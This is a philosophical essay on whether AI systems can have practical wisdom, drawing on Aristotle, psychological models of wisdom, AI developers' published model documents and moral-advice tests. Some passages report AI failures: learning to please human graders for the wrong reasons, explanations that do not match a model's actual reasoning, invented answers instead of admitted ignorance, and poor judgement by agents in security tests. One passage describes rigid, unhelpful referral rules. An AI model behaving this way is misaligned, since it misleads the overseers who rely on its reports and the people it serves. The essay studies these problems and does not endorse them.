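# Can an AI system have practical wisdom without consciousness, emotion or moral responsibility?

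## What practical wisdom is, and what the question asks

Practical wisdom is the settled ability to judge and do what is good in particular situations that no rule decides. A parent uses it to work out how strict to be with a frightened child, and a judge uses it to see that the usual sentence would be unjust in a particular case. Philosophers often use the Greek word for it, phronesis, because the classic account is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in about 350 BC. The Greek word for a practically wise person is phronimos.

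AI systems now give advice on questions of this kind, and people often judge the advice wise. Most writers on the subject assume that these systems feel nothing, have nothing to lose and cannot sensibly be blamed when things go wrong. If that assumption is right and wisdom requires feeling, a stake in the outcome or the ability to answer for a decision, then the advice only looks wise. If wisdom requires none of these, a machine could in principle be wise, and much of what people admire in wise humans would not be wisdom.

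### Aristotle's account

In the sixth book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle lists five states in which the mind reaches truth: craft, scientific knowledge, practical wisdom, philosophic wisdom and intuitive reason, which is the direct grasp of first principles. He identifies practical wisdom largely by ruling out the others. Scientific knowledge, in his sense, concerns what can be proved and cannot be otherwise, such as a theorem about triangles. Practical wisdom must be something else, because the practically wise person is above all good at deliberating, and nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise. Philosophic wisdom differs even more from practical wisdom, because it combines scientific knowledge with intuitive reason. Aristotle notes that people credit Thales and Anaxagoras with philosophic wisdom while noticing that such men are ignorant of their own advantage. His example of practical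 wisdom is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

He also reports that people call some animals practically wise, namely those that show foresight about their own lives. So ordinary Greek usage did not reserve the word for humans. But this wisdom concerned the animal's own good, and it is far from obvious what would be good for an AI system.

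Craft is closer to practical wisdom, because it also deals with things that could turn out one way or another. Aristotle separates the two on two grounds. First, making has a product beyond itself, whereas acting well is its own end. Second, a deliberate mistake is better than an unintended one in craft, but not in practical wisdom. To take a modern example, a carpenter who botches a joint on purpose, to show an apprentice what goes wrong, is a better carpenter than one who can do no better, but someone who betrays a friend on purpose is no wiser than someone who does it by mistake, and is probably less wise. By this criterion, a system that gave wise advice or its opposite, depending on its instructions, would have something closer to a craft.

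Practical wisdom adds an understanding of particulars to general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle compares this understanding to perception, in that we see what to do in a particular case much as we see that a figure is a triangle. He thinks it takes years to acquire. Young people can be excellent mathematicians, because mathematics deals with abstractions, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He says that on matters that depend on experience, they "merely use the proper language", without conviction.

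Aristotle's remark about experience resembles a complaint now made about language models, the AI systems that learn from very large bodies of text. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same passage. It argues that machine learning also means improving through experience, so a machine might acquire practical wisdom once it had learned from realistic data. Whether this is right depends on what experience contributes. Aristotle says that experience takes a long time to gain and makes particulars familiar. He does not say whether a person has to live through the particulars or only needs to know a great many of them.

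Aristotle's emphasis on particulars goes with a doubt about rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics*, he held that circumstances vary too much for any set of rules, however complicated, to solve every practical problem, and he thought the same of medicine and navigation. He still accepted some rules without exception, counting theft and murder as always wrong. In his account, the practically wise person, or phronimos, deliberates about a case and can give reasons for the result, rather than relying on a private hunch.

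Good deliberation, though, involves more than getting what one wants. Aristotle calls the ability to find the means to any goal, good or bad, "cleverness". A swindler who plans well is clever, but his planning gets him "a great evil". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires the right goal and sound reasoning. Someone who reaches the right act from a false premise has not deliberated well, whatever the outcome.

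From here he reaches his most demanding claim, that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He argues that reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and that only a good person sees this premise correctly, because vice distorts people's view of the ends worth pursuing. So a bad person, however clever, starts from a mistaken premise. Being good also takes more than doing good acts. People who do what the law requires unwillingly, in ignorance or for some ulterior reason are not yet just, because a just person chooses just acts for their own sake.

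The argument depends mostly on its middle step, the psychological claim that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's ability to see what matters. A system without appetites would be safe from that corruption. But it would also lack what normally shows people the right ends, which on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading is a good person's habits and emotional orientation. Aristotle had no reason to ask whether something else, such as training on human judgements, could show a system the right ends.

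Aristotle allows that children and animals can be naturally brave or kind without practical wisdom, and he calls this natural virtue. He compares someone who has it to a strong body that moves without sight and so falls hard. Natural virtue becomes full virtue when practical wisdom guides it. Full virtue and practical wisdom develop together, habit first and reasoning later, so his claim that each needs the other is not circular.

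The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the modern version of the contrast, between a virtuous adult and a nice adolescent. Both mean well, but the adolescent makes a mess of things more often, either because they don't know what really benefits people or because they give a minor feature of the situation as much weight as the one that matters. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, put AI at the adolescent's level. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions could behave as natural virtue would. They deny that it could go further, because practical wisdom doesn't follow rules or generalisations from past cases. The comparison is imperfect, because natural virtue in Aristotle consists of good dispositions without reason to guide them, and a system that feels nothing but can explain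 its reasons at length looks more like the reverse.

### Wisdom as a kind of expertise

Some modern philosophers do not accept the distinction between wisdom and craft. In *Wisdom*, Tsai defends a skill model, in which a wise person knows how to live well and the general features of skill explain that knowledge. Jason Swartwood also finds this approach promising but acknowledges several objections from critics who think wisdom and expert skill differ in important ways.

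The view that practical wisdom is a skill faces three recurring objections. First, a skill has a limited domain, while wisdom covers the whole of life. Second, skilled people can take their end for granted, as chess players do with winning, but a wise person has to get the ends right. Third, people can have a skill without caring to use it, which seems impossible with wisdom. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter replies to the third objection that psychologists have found motivation essential to reaching and keeping expertise, and that we do judge skilled performers by their commitment to the ends of their skill.

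A group of philosophers based mainly in Italy has developed the fullest view of this kind, the Aretai model. It treats practical wisdom as ethical expertise and as the only virtue, so that courage, for example, is the name people give to wisdom in the face of danger. An ethical expert stands out from others in a given group in moral perception (noticing what matters in a situation), moral deliberation, the regulation of emotion, and moral motivation. The expert shows these strengths across many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones, when the decision has to take everything into account. This is meant to address the worry about domains. Moral deliberation, in this model, also includes comparing ends.

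The group does not think the four abilities together constitute wisdom. A wine critic's verdict depends on a trained palate, but nobody could work out the verdict from a list of the critic's abilities. Someone might even have all four abilities to the highest degree and still act badly through weakness of will. Psychologists have proposed other lists of components, and the differences matter for testing.

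The Aretai model treats wisdom as a skill, but this only partly supports the idea that a machine could have it. Machines already beat human experts at chess and much else, and it seems a system could perceive and deliberate without feeling anything. But regulating emotion seems to require having emotions, and being motivated seems to require caring, unless both can be described purely by their functions.

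### Consciousness, zombies and functionalism

Whether one can describe them that way depends partly on what "conscious" means. Block (1995) distinguishes two senses in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to hear a trumpet. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling action and speech, whether or not anyone feels anything. Block imagines a patient who is blind in part of his visual field but simply knows that there is an X in it, and can reason from that knowledge without any experience of seeing the X.

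Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple example in which pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a wish for relief, and wincing. On this theory, a silicon system that had a state with that role would be in pain.

A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, the standard version is also a complete physical copy of a person. The functional version is more useful for questions about machines. If functionalism is true, even this version is impossible, because anything that functioned just like a conscious person would be conscious.

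An AI system that writes good advice matches a human adviser in only some of its outputs, so it is not a zombie in either sense. Functionalists care about internal states as well as outputs, so they can doubt that the system feels anything and also think that it has some of a wise person's capacities but lacks others.

### A nurse, an AI system and three questions

In an invented example, a man in a hospice has perhaps a week to live. His daughter has just learned that police have arrested her brother, who has not spoken to their father for years. She asks an experienced hospice nurse whether to tell their father. The nurse advises her to find out first what he wants by mentioning her brother's name and seeing how he responds. If he turns away, she should say no more. If he asks how his son is, she should gently tell him the truth and offer to carry a message. The nurse explains that the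 news can only hurt a man who has let the matter go, but a father who still hopes to make peace has very little time to do it, and a comforting lie would use up that time. That evening, the daughter asks an AI system the same question, and it gives the same advice for the same stated reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a practically wise person does not hide a hurtful truth from someone who really needs to know it. By that standard, the advice is good. No rule determines whether this father needs to know, but both advisers recognized this and suggested a way to find out.

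The system and the nurse give the same advice in the same words, so if anything is missing from the system's advice, it must have to do with the adviser or the situation. The nurse has sat with many dying people and remembers conversations that went badly. She will be on the ward tomorrow, where the daughter can thank or reproach her. The system is usually assumed to have felt nothing, to have nothing to lose, and not to be an appropriate target for reproach. Any of these differences might be part of wisdom itself, or it might be something else that people have good reason to want at a deathbed, such as company or an adviser who shares the burden of having advised.

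Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom, which results in a command about what to do, from understanding, which is sound judgement about what other people say on such matters. The daughter has to make the decision here, so strictly the exchange may show only understanding in the nurse or the system. The nurse has other occasions to show practical wisdom, at work and in her own life.

People who ask whether an AI system is wise may be asking whether it behaves wisely, whether it has the capacity that wisdom consists in, or whether people should call it wise.

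Performance consists of outputs and actions, and competent judges can assess it without knowing what produced them. They need many cases, because one good answer about one dying man proves very little, whether it comes from a nurse or a machine. A system that did well in this case might do badly if the daughter left out an important fact.

Answering the question of capacity requires a theory of what wisdom is and evidence about what goes on inside the system. Stated reasons do not settle it, because a person or a machine can state reasons that had no influence on the advice. Proponents of the Aretai model recommend provisionally supposing that a person who acts well is wise, and letting the person's later conduct confirm or correct this. The supposition is riskier with a system that has learned from the written advice of thousands of thoughtful people, because the system might reproduce their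 conclusions in familiar cases without being able to reach sound ones in new cases.

Arguments about machine wisdom can confuse whether a system behaves wisely with whether it has practical wisdom. Berberich and Diepold propose that if people cannot tell a machine's moral behaviour from a human's, the machine is moral for all practical purposes. They openly set aside whether it has true morality or only simulates it, which is a fair stipulation. But they then discuss what a machine must do to *have* practical wisdom, and a test of behaviour alone cannot establish that. Groff and Symons reason in the opposite direction, from an account of what practical wisdom is to the conclusion that a machine could not correctly decide when honesty should yield to kindness. That is a prediction about performance, and it could be wrong. If a system handled such conflicts as well as wise adults do, across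 new and difficult cases, they would have to accept either that it has practical wisdom or that the performance does not require it.

Answering the other two questions does not settle which word to use. The candidates include "wise", "functionally wise" and "wisdom-supporting", and some people would use "wise" only as a loose description of behaviour. Someone might accept that a system has every capacity on Aristotle's list and still not call it wise, arguing that the word also implies something about how far people should trust an adviser and whether they can hold it to account.

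## How practical judgement works, and whether a machine can do it

To find out whether an AI system can judge wisely, we need an account of what people do when they judge well. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues offer one in *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026). They include psychologists who study wisdom, such as Igor Grossmann, and computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation cannot solve, and they describe the strategies in enough detail that we can ask whether a machine could use each one.

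### Problems that calculation cannot solve

The account starts from three invented people. Willa's children are fighting about money, and she uses her life experience to persuade them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Daphne is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more than she does about a patient's history. Ron is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused it. Most people would call all this wise, but they would not use the word for solving a hard integral or writing a beautiful sonnet. On this account, the difference lies in the kind of problem. An integral has a correct answer, and the question contains everything needed to find it. Willa, Daphne and Ron face what it calls intractable problems, on which analytic techniques such as optimisation do not work.

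In a preprint of the same paper, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) define seven ways a problem can be intractable. The examples in the table are new.

| Kind of problem | What defeats calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict have no common scale | A daughter weighs honesty with her dying father against his peace of mind |
| Transformative | The choice will change what the chooser wants | Someone who has never wanted children considers having one |
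| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary | A government decides how to respond to a new technology |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later | A remark at a family dinner may pass unnoticed or start a feud |
| Non-stationary | The process changes while people are learning about it | A parent's methods stop working as the child grows up |
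| Out-of-distribution | The situation is far outside the judge's experience or data | A doctor meets an illness that she has never seen or read about |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing | A charity chooses among millions of possible combinations of projects |

Some of these categories depend on who is judging. An AI system that has learned from most of the medical literature will encounter fewer unfamiliar illnesses than Daphne does, and faster computers make the last category smaller. So a machine could relieve people of some work that now requires wisdom, by turning problems they find intractable into ordinary ones. But no amount of data provides a common scale for honesty and peace of mind, so any judge, human or machine, would still need judgement to resolve conflicts of value. Both arguments against machine wisdom discussed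 below depend on such conflicts.

### Strategies, and knowing when to use them

People deal with intractable problems partly through what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which suggest what to do about the problem itself. Many of these are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information. Willa may rely on "prioritize family relationships" and Ron on "avoid the worst-case scenario". A heuristic can do better than a fuller analysis, because an analysis that fits every detail of past cases also fits accidents that won't recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. Much folk wisdom consists of heuristics that earlier generations found useful and passed down.

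Ron also uses narrative thinking. He draws on what he knows about voters and how other campaigns turned out to build a story of how his own candidate might lose. Daphne has formal tools as well, such as algorithms that score a patient's risk.

Someone could know many such strategies and still be a fool, because the strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations. This is why the paper gives so much importance to metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. A wise person has to seek the inputs that a strategy needs, as Ron does when he checks whether he has the facts for his scenarios. When strategies conflict, she has to work out which one suits the situation. She also has to check that a strategy's result makes sense before relying on it. Willa, for example, would reconsider urging compromise if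 one of her children were taking advantage of the other.

Checking one's arithmetic is metacognition too, but arithmetic has a clear standard of success. The paper focuses on a narrower group of skills, which it calls perspectival metacognition, for situations where several points of view matter and don't fit neatly together. They include intellectual humility, which is awareness of what one does and doesn't know, and the willingness to defer to people who know more. They also include imagining different ways a situation could develop, noticing what makes a case like or unlike earlier ones, looking for other people's perspectives, and balancing their interests.

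Daphne's case shows how these skills work together. She does not understand her patient's symptoms. Her usual strategies still produce answers, and an equally skilled but less wise cardiologist would probably act on them. Daphne recognises that they are unreliable here, which takes intellectual humility. She then looks for what she is missing and calls her junior colleague, and has to decide whether to trust her own judgement or his. In most disagreements with a junior doctor, her greater expertise would be a good reason to prefer her own view, but here the missing knowledge is about the patient, and he has it. Before adopting his view, she considers whether something unusual about the patient makes his knowledge less relevant.

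The example ends there. A complete version would also have Daphne monitor the outcome. If her colleague's view pointed to a drug that had already made the patient ill, she would go back and look for what they had both missed.

None of these steps is defined in terms of felt experience. Daphne detects a gap in her knowledge, looks for information, compares two sources and checks a result, and a machine could in principle do each of these. The model is therefore one of functional wisdom, meaning the capacities that reliably produce wise judgement.

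The paper comes closest to the subject of consciousness when it discusses how people explain their decisions. On one view, a person consciously notices her ignorance, lowers her confidence because of it, and can later report having done so. On another, which co-author Nick Chater has defended, the mind is "flat". People have no hidden store of reasons to look into, so they infer their reasons from what they did, much as they would infer someone else's. The model is compatible with both views. If the second is right, requiring a wise judge to observe her own reasoning as it happens would rule out Daphne as well as the machine.

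### What the model leaves out

Johnson and colleagues say that metacognition is central to wisdom but is not all of it, and that most psychological models also treat concern for others and for the common good as central. They therefore do not conclude that a machine would be wise if it reliably did everything described above.

Ron checks his facts, imagines failure and looks for what might cause it, all to help his candidate win. He could do this just as well for a candidate who planned to steal public money. In Aristotle's terms, the model so far describes a very high degree of cleverness.

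Johnson and colleagues' comparison of models shows that psychologists disagree about what else wisdom needs. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. This includes knowledge of human nature and of strategies for handling life's problems, and an awareness of context, uncertainty and differences in people's values. Researchers using the model have asked people what a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away should consider and do. Simply calling the idea crazy gets a low score. Someone who scores highly grants that marriage at 15 is usually a bad thing, but asks whether the girl might be terminally ill, newly orphaned or living in a different culture, and how one should talk to her. Nothing in the Berlin model excludes a judge without feelings. The same is true of the Wise Reasoning Model, which consists of humility, flexibility,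 and seeking and integrating other people's viewpoints.

Other models add emotional or moral requirements. The Three-Dimensional Model makes sympathy and compassion part of wisdom, and the MORE Life Experience Model includes sensitivity to emotions and the ability to manage them. In Balance Theory, people must use their knowledge for the common good. Two more recent models are attempts to state what the others share. In one, wise thinking must be morally grounded as well as metacognitively sound, while the other begins with a calm, open-minded and caring emotional state. So psychology has no single definition against which to measure a machine. A system that felt nothing might satisfy the Berlin model completely and fail the Three-Dimensional one, unless it is possible to have compassion without feeling it.

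To explain why good metacognition and concern for others might go together, Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who meet the same partners repeatedly, or who have a reputation to protect, often do best for themselves by putting the common good first. They also report that people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more, and they speculate that wise AI might do so too. The explanation is reasonable for humans, but an AI system may not share these circumstances. A system that talks to millions of strangers and forgets most of them has no long relationships to look after. The correlation is also weak evidence about machines, because the people in those studies presumably already had some concern for others, which metacognition could then guide.

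*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a system will not develop concern for the right things on its own. It relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligence and final goals are logically independent, so an extremely intelligent system could pursue a catastrophic goal without contradicting itself. It concludes that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", in a separate layer that governs what the system optimises. One of its models is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The story supports the use of firm commitments, but it is a doubtful example of wisdom without deliberation, because the rope only restrained Odysseus after he had wisely foreseen that his judgement would fail.

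### The argument that wisdom follows no rule

Groff and Symons argue that no machine could have practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it, no matter how its designers arranged its goals.

1. Practical circumstances are particular and always changing, so no rule or set of rules, however long, picks out the wise act in every case.
2. A machine can act only on rules that someone has coded, on rules or heuristics that guided its training, or on a probability distribution over its training examples.
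3. Acting well where rules and past cases give out takes practical wisdom, including the ability to see which of several competing values matters most this time.
4. Therefore a machine can have good habits at most.

They call this level of morality "nice teenager level". They also point out that there is one true and completely general rule, which is to do what the practically wise person would do, but no programmer could use it.

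Groff and Symons describe a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while the colleague is at a conference. He then gets the chance to see a band he has wanted to hear all his life, in a town too far away for him to get back that night. Many adults would forgive him for going. An adolescent might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be equally unable to weigh the promise against the concert.

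The problem is in the second premise, which uses "rule" in a different sense from the first. In the first premise, a rule is something that one person could state and another could apply. Nobody can state such a rule for recognising a friend's face, but neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples, including in photographs unlike those they learned from. They acquire a very large set of numerical weights, from which nobody could read off a list of conditions. So the lack of a statable rule for a skill doesn't show that a network can't learn it.

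The philosophers Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius draw a more careful conclusion from the same starting point. As Spence (2023) reports in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys*, they say that if no set of principles captures what a wise person understands, people must acquire that understanding through some sort of experience and reflection. Spence presents this as contrary to the view that artificial wisdom is possible. It does count against trying to program wisdom as a set of principles, but it leaves open whether a system that learns from many cases has the right sort of experience, and whether it can reflect. Johnson and colleagues also think that trying to list all the rules would probably fail, for the same reasons that earlier rule-based expert systems failed, and that learning from experience and from other people is more promising.

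Groff and Symons deny that the missing rule is merely too long or complex to write down, and they exclude generalisations from past cases as well as rules. They could therefore reply that whatever a network has learned, it still only connects kinds of circumstance with kinds of response. That is true, but in this broad sense a wise person may follow a rule too. If two situations are alike in every respect, including their histories, an act cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. So some pattern, however complicated, connects situations with right acts. Experiments, not a definition of practical wisdom, have to settle whether a network could learn enough of that pattern from a limited number of cases to judge new ones well.

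Groff and Symons base their argument on a theory of causation. They hold that things act through powers, and that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise no regular sequence of events can describe. They reject the view that causation is only a matter of laws or regular sequences. They say that anyone who believes in practical wisdom as Aristotle described it has to give up that view, so readers who keep it will find the argument much less persuasive. Readers who accept powers still need a reason to think that a trained network can't have this one. Groff and Symons attribute powers to artefacts as well as to living things, and they say that the wise human has the power of practical wisdom "by stipulation". They assume that training can only produce regularities, and they don't explain why years of upbringing and practice can give this power to a brain when training could not give it to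 a network.

Groff and Symons also argue from a regress. Suppose developers train a medical system on examples of respect for persons and on examples of fairness in sharing scarce treatments. When the two conflict, the system needs a way of deciding between them. Groff and Symons ask whether a lesson learned from a third set of examples would itself need ranking against others. But the regress starts only if the system learns each principle separately and then needs a further lesson to rank them. Developers can instead train it on whole cases that involve both considerations, with an overall verdict for each case. The system then learns how much each consideration weighs when the other is present, and the weights can vary from case to case. Human beings also have to stop somewhere, and Aristotle's wise person stops at something like perception.

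Groff and Symons's remarks about conformism are harder to answer. A system that learns from human judgements tends towards what is normal in those judgements, and they compare it to a teenager under the influence of friends. If most people would get a hard case wrong, the system may get it wrong too. This is not inevitable, because people can often recognise better advice than they could have given, and training can reward a system for producing it. But this works only if somebody can recognise the better advice, and in some cases people disagree about what is right. The painter Gauguin, for example, left his wife and children to work in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because the paintings are so good, but would not excuse a bad painter who did the same. With more data about these reactions, a system could learn how people divide over Gauguin, but not who is right. However, a young person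 learning from elders who disagree would have the same difficulty, so it does not separate machines from people as sharply as the argument requires.

### Learning to judge, or learning to please a judge

Johnson and colleagues raise a problem about training that does not depend on Aristotle or any theory of powers. Developers typically reward a system for its outputs and not for the reasoning behind them, so a system can learn to please human judges for the wrong reasons. Such a system would often make the same decisions as a wise person without being wise.

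Suppose the people rating a medical AI system's answers like the humility of "consult a colleague who knows the patient". The system might learn to recommend this whenever a case looks difficult. That would be exactly the right advice in Daphne's case, but the system would also give it in an emergency where a ten-minute delay would kill the patient, because it never learned what consultation is for.

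The paper proposes two remedies. Developers could first train a system to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as when to be humble, and then train it to carry the strategy out. Or they could ask it for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only when both are right. The second method has a weakness, because the strategy a system states may not be the one that produced its answer. The paper itself cites research in which models gave explanations that did not match their reasoning.

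They also consider the possibility that no training would be enough, just as no amount of conversation will teach a squirrel to talk. They acknowledge, though, that models already do some planning, for instance when preparing a rhyme in a poem. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Within each step, information passes through the network's layers in one direction only, which might make it hard for a model to examine its own thinking. But this limitation applies only within a single step. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use what it has already written as it continues, so it can find and correct mistakes.

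Most of the failures they list, such as inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance, come from research on models from 2024 and 2025. These failures are poor evidence of permanent limits in this kind of architecture, and tests of newer models are a better guide to how it behaves now.

### The argument about final goals

Aristotle's wise person also has to get the ends right, and some people doubt that an AI system could even think about its ends. Tsai, who defends the possibility of artificial wisdom, sets out this doubt as a formal argument in order to answer it. The premises are that an agent is genuinely wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of its domain, that an intelligent agent cannot do this, and that an artificial wisdom system would be, at its core, an intelligent agent. The conclusion is that such a system could not be genuinely wise.

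The argument is about systems like a chess program, which searches for winning moves but cannot judge whether winning is the right aim. A father playing chess with his six-year-old may decide to lose because the child is discouraged.

In *Wisdom*, Tsai responds to the parallel objection that skilled people take their ends as given by arguing that experts can and should deliberate about the ends they pursue. This argument concerns human skill, but it removes much of the support for the second premise. If great skill at finding means does not stop a person from thinking about ends, it is not clear why it must stop a machine.

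The argument also seems to use "intelligent agent" in two senses. If the phrase covers everything that is intelligent, the second premise is false, because human beings are intelligent and deliberate about their goals. If it covers only agents that have intelligence and nothing else, the premise may be true, but then claiming that an artificial system must be such an agent begs the question. Bostrom's point that intelligence and goals are independent doesn't help the argument. It shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good ends, which is compatible with an intelligent system reasoning about its ends and changing them.

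Deliberating about a final goal partly means working out what a vague goal amounts to in a particular case. A doctor's goal is health, but a doctor treating a frail woman of ninety has to decide whether health now means a longer life or more comfortable days. She can do this without deriving the answer from a higher goal. Similarly, the AI system in the hospice example was presumably trained to be helpful, and it had to work out what helping this daughter meant. It suggested that she find out what her father wanted to know, which at least looks like the result of deliberating about a final goal. Whether anything inside the system corresponds to that deliberation is a separate question, as it is with all its advice.

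Deliberation about ends can also lead someone to give up a goal altogether, as when a lawyer decides that winning cases for a particular client is not worth doing. This kind of deliberation is harder to find in a machine, because a system might write a persuasive criticism of the goal its developers gave it and then pursue that goal exactly as before. The fact that the goal came from developers is less of an obstacle, since people also get their first ends from others, through upbringing, and later examine some of them in light of the rest. The argument succeeds only if a trained system could never change what it does as a result of such an examination, and the contrast between intelligence and wisdom does not show this.

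### From lists of rules to trained judgement

Groff and Symons use Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, as their example of moral training. Its developers trained it to follow a short list of rules, which forbade it to lie, pretend to have a body or promote conspiracy theories. According to Groff and Symons, it followed the rules fairly reliably but could not decide between them when they conflicted, and it never deliberated about the rules themselves. It had no definition of a conspiracy theory and avoided such theories by rejecting answers that resembled examples people had labelled. Sparrow fits their picture of a machine with habits and no judgement very well, but it is an outdated example of how developers train AI systems.

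Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in a similar way. The constitution it published for Claude in 2023 was a list of separate principles, some taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Sparrow's rules. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long document that explains its reasons and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. The new constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make it harder for users to manipulate a model. But rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. One example in the constitution is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it does not help the person might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping people. The document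 keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the revised version, OpenAI asks models to serve what people value and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is. A model therefore has to judge when instructions are not the clearest sign.

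Anthropic's constitution undermines one part of the argument that wisdom follows no rule. Groff and Symons describe a machine that never thinks about its own heuristics, but Anthropic now wants Claude to weigh principles against one another and understand the reasons for them. The company largely agrees with Aristotle about the limits of rules. However, such documents record developers' aims, and a model trained on them could still have learned only to sound judicious, which is the problem that Johnson and colleagues describe. *Architectural Wisdom* makes a similar objection to training on human deliberation in general. The patterns a system learns may look wise but still fail in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to mislead it. That is a serious practical worry, although nobody can guarantee how a wise person will behave under such pressure either.

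The constitution and the Model Spec provide more mixed evidence on the argument about final goals. Both give a model considerable freedom to work out what a goal such as helpfulness requires in a particular conversation, but not to replace its basic priorities. OpenAI sets firm boundaries and makes everything within them subject to human oversight. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its wider ethical judgement, because training might have given Claude mistaken values that neither it nor the company has noticed. Aristotle also thought that some acts were always wrong, so fixed limits do not by themselves exclude wisdom. And a judge who has reason to suspect that her own values are distorted might be wise to accept a check on them, as Daphne accepts one on her diagnosis. She works out for herself that she needs the check, however, whereas Claude's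 developers decided in advance that Claude needed one and trained it to agree.

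## What tests of AI judgement have found

Experiments can help show whether a model has learned to judge well or only to sound judicious. In most of them, a model reads about a dilemma, recommends something and gives its reasons. A few test what a model does when it is carrying out a task rather than giving advice. Models have done well as advisers, but as agents they have sometimes shown very poor judgement, most clearly in some security tests that went wrong in 2026.

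### Blind comparisons with human advice

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by seeing whether people could tell its written conversation from a human's. Half a century later, Allen and colleagues suggested a moral version. In one form, judges compare the quality of the moral answers instead of trying to spot the machine.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and rated GPT-4's higher than the human ones on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which evaluations came from a machine, they identified them well enough that GPT-4 failed that part of the test. Aharoni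 and colleagues suspect that participants may have recognised GPT-4's evaluations by their higher quality. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers a different explanation, that GPT-4's answers showed less emotional engagement. If so, participants could detect this difference even in answers they had just rated as more virtuous.

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people how far they agreed with judgements written by humans and by language models, and whether they thought a machine had written each one. Participants generally preferred the models' judgements, but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had written it. This is a good reason to hide the source in such experiments. It also means that people's stated distrust of machine advice is weak evidence about its quality.

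Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a harder comparison, the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Participants judged the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to be slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than the column's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that GPT-4o also did slightly better than a representative sample of Americans.

By 2025, ordinary readers liked a model's moral advice at least as much as a professional's. But they were rating how the advice read, and nobody followed it or checked whether it would have left the people in the dilemmas better off. Readers may also have been responding to style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, which draws on these same studies, suggests that sophisticated language affects how intelligent a model seems. A fluent, well-organised answer can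 miss the most important fact, and a reader who also missed it would rate the answer highly.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

One way around this is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) did this for 1,000 scenarios. Some are everyday questions, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system must make a decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and another reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight, from 3 for critically important to -3 for critically harmful.

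The researchers used half of the scenarios to test 14 models. They had another language model grade the models' "thinking traces", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, although for some commercial models they had only summaries of it. The grading model agreed well with human graders, scoring about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in the category where it did worst.

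The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, meeting 81% of the criteria on average. They met about half of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, reasoning clearly and giving useful guidance. They did worst, at 48%, on what *MoReBench* calls logical process, which means explaining how the considerations in a case affect one another and justifying the trade-offs between them. (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but its figures for the individual models average 48%.) Logical process is the part of the test closest to practical wisdom. Two Claude models did particularly badly on useful guidance. In their traces, they tended to analyse a dilemma in a detached way and then recommend a "nuanced compromise" without saying what anyone should do.

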